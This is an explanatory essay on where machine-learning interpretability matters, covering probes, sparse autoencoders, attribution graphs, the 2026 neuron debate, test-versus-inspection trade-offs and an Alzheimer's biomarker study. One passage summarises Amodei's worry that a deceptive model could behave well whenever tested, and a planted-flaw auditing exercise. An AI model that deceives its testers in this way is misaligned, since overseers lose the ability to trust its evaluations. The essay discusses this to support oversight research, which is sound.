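# Where interpretability matters most: medicine, law, self-driving, drug discovery and failed training runs

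## What it means to interpret a model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it gives a particular output. A programmer chooses the general form of the model's calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A model may have three parameters or hundreds of billions. Because nobody writes these numbers by hand, a model can do well on every test its makers set even if nobody can state the rule it follows.

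*Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, lists several reasons to interpret a model: to improve it, to justify its outputs to other people, and to discover something about the world from what it has learned. A doctor, a judge, a crash investigator and a chemist want different things from an explanation, but they use the same few methods.

### Readable models and black boxes

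People can understand some models without any special method. Suppose a hospital scores each patient's risk by adding one point for being over 70, two for kidney disease and one for taking a certain drug. Anyone who can add can follow every step. Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning that it is simple or constrained enough for a person to read its actual calculation. A black box is a model whose workings are too complex for people to follow, or which its owner keeps secret, so even this scoring rule would be a black box if the hospital refused to publish it.

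People usually interpret a black box through a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. Often the method builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation can match the original for the wrong reason. Suppose the hospital keeps its scoring rule secret, and an analyst sees only the patients and their scores. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for kidney disease, so 96 of 100 patients have both the disease and the drug, or neither. The analyst proposes a simpler rule: one point for being over 70, three for the drug, and none for kidney disease. This rule gives the same score as the hospital's for 96 of the 100 patients.

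The analyst's rule still misdescribes the calculation. A patient over 70 who has kidney disease and takes the drug scores 4 under either rule. If she stops taking the drug, her score falls to 3 under the hospital's rule and 1 under the analyst's. A man whose record lists kidney disease by mistake would conclude from the analyst's rule that correcting the record wouldn't change his score, when it would actually fall by two points. A researcher using the analyst's rule to look for causes of illness would study the drug.

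An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computed, and it can agree with the model's outputs without being faithful. The analyst's error shows only in the four patients who have either the drug or the disease but not both, and in real data such cases may be rare or missing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin bases her case against relying on black-box models, even with explanations, in high-stakes decisions on this possible mismatch. A language model's stated reasoning, the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer, may also fail to match what the model computed.

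People can see a model's true calculation and still not understand it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. One of their examples is the decision tree, a model that produces its output through a chain of questions, each depending on the last answer. Every question is visible, but a tree with a great many branches is more than anyone can hold in mind. Even a drawing of a tree can mislead. They cite an experiment in which people asked for the most important feature tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily the right answer. A short formula is also hard to understand if the quantities in it mean nothing to the reader. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends partly on who is looking, since a tree that satisfies its engineer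 may be no use to a patient.

Sokol and Vogt also make the distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanations less sharp. A program can search the oversized tree for a small change to a patient's facts that would have led to a different verdict. Although the program runs separately, after the verdict, its explanation is faithful to the tree because it uses the tree's own structure. The analyst's rule went wrong because it was based on a stand-in for the model, not because it was produced afterwards.

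The small explanation extracted from the big tree is local, meaning it accounts for one output. A global explanation covers what the model does in general. The hospital's published rule gives both, since it holds for every patient and also breaks one woman's score of 4 into 1, 2 and 1. With larger models, people often have to settle for local explanations. A local explanation may be all a person needs to contest a decision, but a scientist trying to learn a general pattern needs more. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one, because a change that would have altered one patient's verdict may be irrelevant to the next patient's.

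The most common local tool is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of a particular input contributed to the model's output. One way to get these scores is to remove a part and see how the output changes. Deleting kidney disease from the woman's record lowers her score from 4 to 2, so the disease contributed 2. For an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and software often shows their scores as a heat map over the picture. The method is harder to trust when the parts interact, or when it is unclear what should replace a deleted part (such as a grey patch or an average patch), because different choices can divide the credit differently. Even at its best, a heat map marks a location without identifying what the model picked up there.

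### Reading a network's internal activity

Attribution relates a model's output to its input but leaves out what happens between them. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern image and language systems, consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network into one new number, its activation. Whoever runs the model can see all of this internal activity, but it is hard to work out what it means.

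A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from this activity. Researchers train it on activity recorded from many examples, each labeled for that property, and can then apply it to new activity. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons. If their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network deals with cats, those numbers define a direction, and activity far along it counts as evidence of cats.

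A successful probe shows that information about the property is present, but not that the model uses it. If a neural network replaced the hospital's rule and kept track of the drug but ignored kidney disease, a probe for kidney disease could still be right for 96 of the 100 patients by using the network's information about the drug. Even if the network did represent the disease itself, it might not use that information to compute the score.

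To test whether the activity a probe reads affects a model's output, researchers weaken or strengthen that activity along the probe's direction, or replace it with activity from another example, and then let the model continue running. If the output changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the activity helps produce it. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information somewhere the researchers didn't change.

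A probe also finds only what researchers thought to look for. They began using sparse autoencoders partly to get around this limit, and partly because single neurons seemed hopeless as units of meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no evident connection. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to undo this mixing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes how it learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activations. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list.

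The features have no labels at first. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and proposes a label, which is a hypothesis. According to the Astral Codex Ten guide, the early excitement about these features faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Features also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

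### How far the tools reach in late 2026

The most detailed accounts of how a commercial language model produces its output came from a method related to the sparse autoencoder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, where most of them worked. They trained 30 million features to replace the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output, and drew these influences as an attribution graph.

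When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed one path from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas, and another that was more direct. To check that the original model used the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. A probe alone could have shown only that information about Texas was present in the model's activity.

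The researchers estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the ones that worked. Even those cover a small fraction of what the model does. The features never match the model's original activity exactly, so the graph includes the difference as error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes as given the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another. An attribution graph can therefore be unfaithful in the same way as the analyst's rule, which is why experiments on the original model matter more than the graph.

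*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability start-up Goodfire published in October 2026, claims that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. A neuron in one image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars had served as textbook evidence that a single neuron can have unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

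In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had put the interpretable share at about 1.7%, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. The 2023 figure came from an older model, GPT-2, and a stricter test. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. This estimate and the 1.7% figure cover the same model but use different criteria for interpretability.

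Whether a neuron does one job depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as one meaning with offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what one considers "one thing".

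A technical paper from Goodfire in November avoids part of this dispute by testing what the descriptions can predict. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. Most of the neurons had a single role, or one whose effects far outweighed the others', though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are truly polysemantic.

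Their case also depends on weak activations mattering little. Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture of experts, a model that sends each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this result comes from one model and that the test did not change a shared sub-network that is always on. With the shared part included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token, a word or piece of a word, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron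 is clear, that is a lot to read for one token. The average rise in error can also be small when the rise on unusual inputs is large, and those inputs are where one would look for serious mistakes.

Other work from the same autumn gives mixed evidence on how interpretable individual neurons are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a layer's most active neurons explain most of its computation and are about as interpretable as learned features. Much of what the learned features add varies from one training run to the next, although it includes further concepts that people can recognise. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is less encouraging about ordinary networks. In its test, a language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to sort 20 new texts by whether they activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly for a network designed to keep few neurons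 active, a 43% improvement on a comparable ordinary network. This implies that the score for the ordinary network was around 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This can be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, since one can have a fair label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a diagnosis or a legal argument. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda also worries about such combinations, because a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless by itself but nobody can yet guarantee what it contributes when it fires with others.

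## Why learning tasks and costly errors call for a look inside

Interpreting a large model takes a lot of work, and the resulting account may be incomplete or wrong. Most people who use models never attempt it, often with good reason. A post office that sorts letters with a neural network can count how many reach the right towns. Looking inside starts to make sense when such a count isn't enough, either because people want to learn something the output doesn't show or because the model might fail badly in ways that no test covers.

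### Incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, a gap between what people want from a system and what its stated objective and tests capture. Training can only improve what someone has expressed as a number, so a model can score very well and still fail at any part of the goal which that number leaves out.

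Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which can be measured. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a missile whose position is estimated from several sensors. The estimate may be poor, but engineers can calculate its likely error and plan accordingly. The same is true of errors from a small data set or a weak sensor. With incompleteness, nobody has a way to measure the error. A hospital might know how often its risk model errs on patients like those in its records and still have no idea what the model does with a record with a typing mistake.

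Scientific understanding is one of their cases. Nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so nobody can train a model to maximise it. The best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and turn those into knowledge. With safety, the problem is more practical, since engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or check its output for every possible input. With ethics, people's notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program. Even if they explicitly protect certain groups, they can miss a bias they never considered. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, picked up gender stereotypes from ordinary text, and researchers noticed only afterwards.

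Sometimes the stated objective is a stand-in for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. A doctor who can read the system's calculation will notice the omission, but one who sees only good cholesterol forecasts may not. Trade-offs between objectives can also be left unspecified, as when a hospital defines both privacy and accuracy exactly but hasn't settled how much of one to give up for the other.

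Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that explanation is only one way to deal with such gaps. Researchers have formally defined some kinds of fairness and privacy, then made rigorous progress on them without interpreting any models. The hospital could likewise include adherence in the objective and test for it. Incompleteness is therefore a reason to look inside a model mainly when people can't yet say, or can't measure, what is missing.

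### Learning from a model and acting on its output

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, reaches a similar view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The usual scores only compare a model's predictions with the right answers. Lipton infers that if people also ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score doesn't include. How much the score leaves out depends on whether they want to act on the model's output or learn from the model.

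A hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare for tomorrow has a doing task, which is complete once the forecast is right. A researcher who wants to know what makes patients ill has a learning task. An accurate forecast shows that the records contain some useful pattern, but she still has to find out what the pattern is and whether it reflects a cause. In one of Lipton's examples, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, so a model can learn to call every orange object a basketball and be right on every test picture from that set. That is enough for sorting those pictures, but it would teach a person nothing about what distinguishes a basketball.

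The distinction predates the current models. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) separates explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new observations. The goal affects the work from the start, including which data people collect. For example, the barrel a wine ages in may help explain its quality, but someone predicting that quality while the grapes are still on the vine can't use data about the barrel.

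The Netflix Prize shows how much predicting can differ from explaining. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. One of the leading teams found that details such as a film's actors and director did not make its best models more accurate, but knowing which films a customer had chosen to rate did. The team blended many models, some hard to interpret. Shmueli points out that a researcher trying to explain why people like certain films would need the details about films, and a model whose parts correspond to a theory of taste.

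A false model can even predict better than a true one. For a new case, the expected squared error of a model's prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is variation that no model could predict. Bias is error from using the wrong form of model, and variance is error from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but a forecaster wants the lowest total error and will leave out a real cause if that lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias.

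Shmueli gives the condition under which leaving out one variable improves the predictions of an ordinary linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. The variance of the noise has to exceed the square of the variable's true effect, multiplied by the amount the variable varies independently of those that remain. This is more likely when the data are noisy, the sample is small, or the variables nearly always move together.

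In the earlier hospital example, kidney disease and the drug nearly always go together. Suppose that of 100 patients, 48 have both, 48 have neither, two have only the disease and two take only the drug. Suppose too that the disease lengthens a hospital stay by two days, the drug has no effect, and stays otherwise vary with a standard deviation of five days. The variation in the disease that can't be predicted from the drug, summed over the 100 patients, is 3.84. Multiplying this by the square of the disease's effect gives 2² × 3.84, or about 15.4, which is less than the noise variance of 5² = 25. A model that uses only the drug will therefore predict the stays of similar patients slightly better, on average, than a model that uses both. The hospital can use the drug-only model to plan its beds, but a doctor who took it as an explanation of why patients stay longer would withdraw the drug,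 which would not shorten their stays.

If the doctor looked inside this model, she would see exactly what it computes but could still draw the wrong conclusion about the disease. Cynthia Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In Lipton's example, a readable model may associate vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Doctors presumably vaccinate frail people more often, so a model that lacks those inputs can make the vaccine look harmful. Interpreting a model can give a scientist a hypothesis, but she needs an experiment or a careful causal analysis to test it.

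One project can include both learning and doing tasks. Shmueli treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as separate dimensions, so a model has some of each. In her example, economists who studied 461 eBay coin auctions wanted to know what affects the final price, and they left out the number of bidders because it depends on the bidders' own choices. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should include the number of bidders so far, since it predicts the price well. Shmueli thinks that some of the accurate forecasting models are picking up competition between bidders, which nobody measures directly. If so, economists have found something to explain through a model built for a doing task. Similarly, an engineer can use one model of engine data both to schedule repairs and to design a better car.

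A doing task can also turn into a learning task without warning. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, a reply to Doshi-Velez and Kim, agrees that many people don't care how a model works as long as it recommends films they like, but adds that this holds only until something goes wrong. The people responsible then need to know why the model failed and what to change, which they can't learn from its past accuracy. A company that never expected to need an explanation may therefore need one at short notice, and it will struggle to produce one if it has kept no record of the model's inputs or internal activity.

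### Why high stakes are not enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system can sometimes be used without explanation even when lives depend on it. Their examples of systems that need no explanation are advertising servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. A badly chosen advertisement does little harm, but they also exempt collision avoidance, where a failure can kill hundreds of people. Their reason is that engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use, so people can trust them even though they are imperfect.

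When errors would be serious and tests can't cover the ways a system might fail, it is worth looking inside the system. Some systems have too many possible inputs to test. Engineers can check whether any sensor reading on a fixed list would make a car drive off the road by ten centimetres, but they have no such list for safe driving in a city, and road testing alone would take an impractical number of miles.

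A large test set can also have the same flaw as the training data. One well-known model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because the asthmatic patients in its records had received more aggressive care. Testing it on more records from hospitals with the same practice would only have confirmed the pattern.

Other failures appear only after people start using the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any more likely to repay. A model tested on last year's borrowers can become less reliable as more people learn the trick. Anyone who can read the model can see that a higher limit raises the score, and can anticipate the problem before any loans go bad.

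There are also good reasons to accept a black box. Its errors may do little harm compared with the value of its correct answers, as in advertising. Or it may give the best results available, as when it helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. The second reason is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as best and know how much harm the errors do. A model that does well on average but badly for one group of patients can do harm that the average doesn't show.

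A black box can also be useful in research. A network trained on photographs of the retina could tell men's eyes from women's, a difference that eye specialists had not noticed. This gave researchers a new question, but they could not work out from the network's output alone what the difference was.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that companies avoid using AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. For some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, the law may require an explanation that the model's owner can't give. He also points out that models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but biologists have learned little about those sequences from the models.

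Amodei's most distinctive argument is that a model's behaviour in tests would be weak evidence if the model could learn to mislead people, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever it was tested. He compares such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A larger test of the same kind would add little, so the model's internal activity is more promising to examine. He hopes for an equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems. He would bet on interpretability achieving this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

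The essay's evidence is more modest than its goal. In one experiment, a team deliberately introduced a problem into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This suggests the tools can help, but the teams knew there was a problem to find, while the owner of a new model doesn't know whether there is one. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues worked for only a minority of prompts, so they are also far from a general scan. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability, and says openly that Anthropic will try to gain an advantage from it in industries that value explanations.

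Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models. Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, suspects that explanation may never win a race against complexity, but finds this less worrying than it sounds because models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect. That seems right for film recommendations, but it is less reassuring to a bank or hospital that needs to know the worst a model might do.

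### Objections from Krishnan and London

Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a requirement for AI. One of her complaints in *Against Interpretability*, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, is that the word is too vague. People who ask for an understandable model often fail to say whether they want to understand the prediction, the workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. This is a fair complaint about the general demand for interpretability, but a particular task usually makes clear what needs to be understood. A doctor who worries that a model relies on the wrong part of a scan wants to know which part it used and doesn't need a full account of the network.

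Krishnan also argues that causes are not justifications. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe how their neurons fired, they have not given you a reason. Similarly, an applicant refused a loan needs a reason she can dispute, and a diagram of the bank's network doesn't give her one. An engineer may need the cause instead. If a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the data at hand but has no valid link to it, the engineer needs to know that, even though the shortcut doesn't justify the answer.

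Krishnan's remaining objection is that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and should pursue those goals directly with whatever tools work. This is largely right for doing tasks, where interpretability has to compete with better tests, better data and closer supervision. The objection is weaker for learning tasks, because understanding what the model has found is close to the goal. Pedeferri also notes that Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

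The philosopher Alex John London argues that preferring interpretable models in medicine can harm patients. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. If a more accurate model is harder to interpret, choosing the simpler one exposes patients to more errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for those errors.

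Medical history gives him some support. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory led them to harm patients needlessly until clinical trials showed it was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model doesn't automatically make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret its output and decide what to do, and they may ignore a system they don't understand. How much accuracy they need also varies. In another group's study, a pathologist was happy for the software just to point out suspicious areas and said it didn't have to be very accurate, because a person would examine them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether designers must give up accuracy to make a model interpretable.

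An accurate model doesn't always help patients, but a clinical trial can measure its benefit without anyone looking inside it. Suppose a black box misses 5 cancers in every 100 and a readable model misses 8. A trial could show whether doctors using the readable model catch the three extra cancers it misses, or whether being able to read it makes no difference. An unfaithful explanation that sounds convincing might persuade doctors to adopt a model just as well as a faithful one, which weakens the argument that they will only adopt what they understand.

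In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes the more specific position that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it threatens either of two goals: ensuring that a model works beyond the data used to develop it, and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together. London's argument is strongest where neither goal is in much doubt, as when a model has done well on many different groups of patients and a doctor can use its answer as it stands.

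### When to inspect and when to test more

A rough calculation makes it easier to compare inspection with its alternatives. All the numbers here are illustrative.

expected harm avoided = chance of a hidden flaw × chance that inspection finds it × harm if missed

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. Inspection would find the flaw half the time, and a missed flaw would harm 20 patients. The expected harm avoided is 0.10 × 0.50 × 20, or one patient. If the same chances applied to an advertising model whose flaw would lose $2,000, inspection would save an expected $100. A day of an engineer's time probably costs more than that, so the advertiser should skip the inspection. Both calculations assume whoever finds the flaw can fix it or stop using the model in time.

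Inspection can also lead people to reject a sound model. Suppose a hospital rejects 20% of sound models this way, and each would have spared four patients. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.20 × 4, or 0.72 patients, which removes most of the gain even before the cost of inspection. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the loss becomes 1.08 patients and inspection does more harm than good. An unreliable method can easily have such a rate, since someone who trusts a misleading feature label, for instance, may see a problem that isn't there.

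The hospital might do better to spend the money on testing. If the flaw affects one patient in every 100, another 1,000 records will almost certainly include an affected patient. A test that detected the flaw 90% of the time would prevent harm to 0.10 × 0.90 × 20 = 1.8 patients, compared with one patient for inspection. But if the flaw affects only one patient in 10,000, 1,000 records have only about a 9.5% chance of including an affected patient. Testing would then prevent harm to at most 0.19 patients, and the hospital would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of including a case. It would also need to know the right answer for that patient to recognise the error.

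Good tests also reduce the value of a later inspection. Suppose the hospital's tests catch 80% of serious flaws and never fail a sound model. Of every 100 models, 10 would have a serious flaw and 8 of those would fail, leaving 92 that pass, 2 of them flawed. A model that passes therefore has about a 2.2% chance of being flawed. If inspection still finds half of these flaws, it now avoids harm to about 0.22 patients on average. For a collision avoidance system with a long record of validation, the chance of a serious unknown flaw may be so small that inspection adds very little, even though a crash would be a disaster.

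Testing is often the better choice for an auditor, whose job may be to establish that a system is treating people badly. *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, argues that audits are meant to determine whether something is going wrong, and that finding out where is a separate matter. If a health-care system treats Black patients worse than others, records of how it has treated patients can show this without access to its code. But the people who have to repair the system may need to know which input or which step in the calculation is responsible, and more records of the same unfair treatment may not tell them.

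In a learning task, more testing is rarely a substitute for looking inside the model. A biologist whose model has predicted 1,000 proteins correctly gains some confidence from another 1,000, but she is no closer to knowing what the model has found. If she looks inside and misreads the model, her laboratory can end up searching for a mechanism that doesn't exist. If an experiment takes six months and one in ten of her readings is right, she should expect to spend about five years of laboratory time on each discovery. A quick check that removes half of the false readings before the experiments begin would cut this to a little under three years.

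## Reading new biology out of a trained model

Getting from a model's internal activity to a fact about living things usually takes four steps. A biologist finds a feature that the model relies on and states a hypothesis about what it means. She then builds a simple model to check whether the hypothesis holds for new cases, and finally tests the hypothesis in an experiment.

### Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA

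One project has completed the first three steps. The start-up Prima Mente had a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but its researchers didn't know which signal in the blood the model was using. They had thousands of possible biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, and had to choose which to test in the laboratory, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes what the two companies found inside the model.

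The model, Pleiades, is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for one letter of the sequence or for a methyl group, a chemical mark that helps control which genes a cell uses. Pleiades learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, and neither task involved a diagnosis.

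The diagnosis came from a second network, which Prima Mente trained on samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells, and the data included more than 30 billion of them. The team kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of numbers. The second network combined these lists into a summary of each region, then combined those into a summary of each person, from which it made a prediction.

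Probes that Goodfire trained on the last layer of Pleiades predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. To find out which information the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if each feature became slightly stronger. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnostic performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

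Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's, but fragment length also has a biological meaning. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters wrap around the core of each spool, or 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. When a cell dies, enzymes cut mostly between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. Unusually short fragments may mean that something disturbed the packing. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths as a way to detect tumours early, but Goodfire says nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's.

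Goodfire also plotted the activity for different fragments in three dimensions, where it formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length. Goodfire took how the curve bends around 147 and 167 letters as a sign that Pleiades represents those lengths differently. This evidence is weak because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

The nine features suggested the hypothesis that Alzheimer's changes the lengths of DNA fragments from certain regions. To test it, Goodfire took seven measures of length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. It replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions to reduce the effect of differences in how laboratories processed the samples. It then resampled the 81 people at random 100 times, chose the most useful measures each time, and kept the 11 that it chose at least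 90 times. It used these 11 in a logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

The regression is a stand-in for Pleiades and may be as unfaithful to it as the analyst's rule was to the hospital's secret scores. But Goodfire wanted a claim about blood, which it could check on new people even if the regression misdescribed the model.

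### What a test on 25 people can show

Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

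| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. For fragment length, the interval runs from barely better than guessing to excellent. It excludes 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the data from these 25 people are some evidence of a signal. The evidence that fragment length works better than methylation is weaker, because the true value for methylation could be as high as 0.79. Goodfire gives an interval for each model, but it would need an interval for the difference between them to show that one is better than the other.

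The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose 12 of the 25 were patients and 13 were healthy. That makes 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 means the model ranks about 122 of them correctly. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 13 pairs would reverse and the AUROC would fall by 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 gained by adding methylation and cell types to fragment length.

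*The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies* (2026) warns that blood tests for Alzheimer's can also look better than they are when researchers develop and evaluate a model on the same people. Goodfire avoided the most obvious form of this mistake by keeping the 25 people out of the training data. But it compared six models on them, so the best score is probably a little too high.

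Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51, interval 0.41–0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier can also fail on new data because a laboratory handled the samples differently. Goodfire's interpretation would be more convincing if the classifier detected Alzheimer's but not Parkinson's in samples that one laboratory had collected and sequenced the same way.

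### What the model uses and what is true of the disease

A larger cohort would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't explain why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods identify what drives a model's predictions, which may be the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection. For example, if clinics left patients' blood standing longer than healthy volunteers' blood before processing it, white blood cells could break down in the tube and release their DNA, changing the mix of fragment lengths. A model that relied on this difference would have learned a shortcut, as image models in medicine sometimes do.

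Goodfire's design gives some protection against this. The ranks would stay the same if an artefact lengthened every fragment in a sample equally, but they could change if it affected some regions more than others. An artefact found only in the Oxford samples would probably not help on OPTIMA, but one common to both cohorts would.

Some of the informative regions lie within 10,000 DNA letters of genes that have a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's. Prima Mente had already limited the search to regions that matter in relevant cell types, where such genes were more likely to turn up, so finding them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Goodfire says further work is needed to show that these regions control the genes or help cause the disease.

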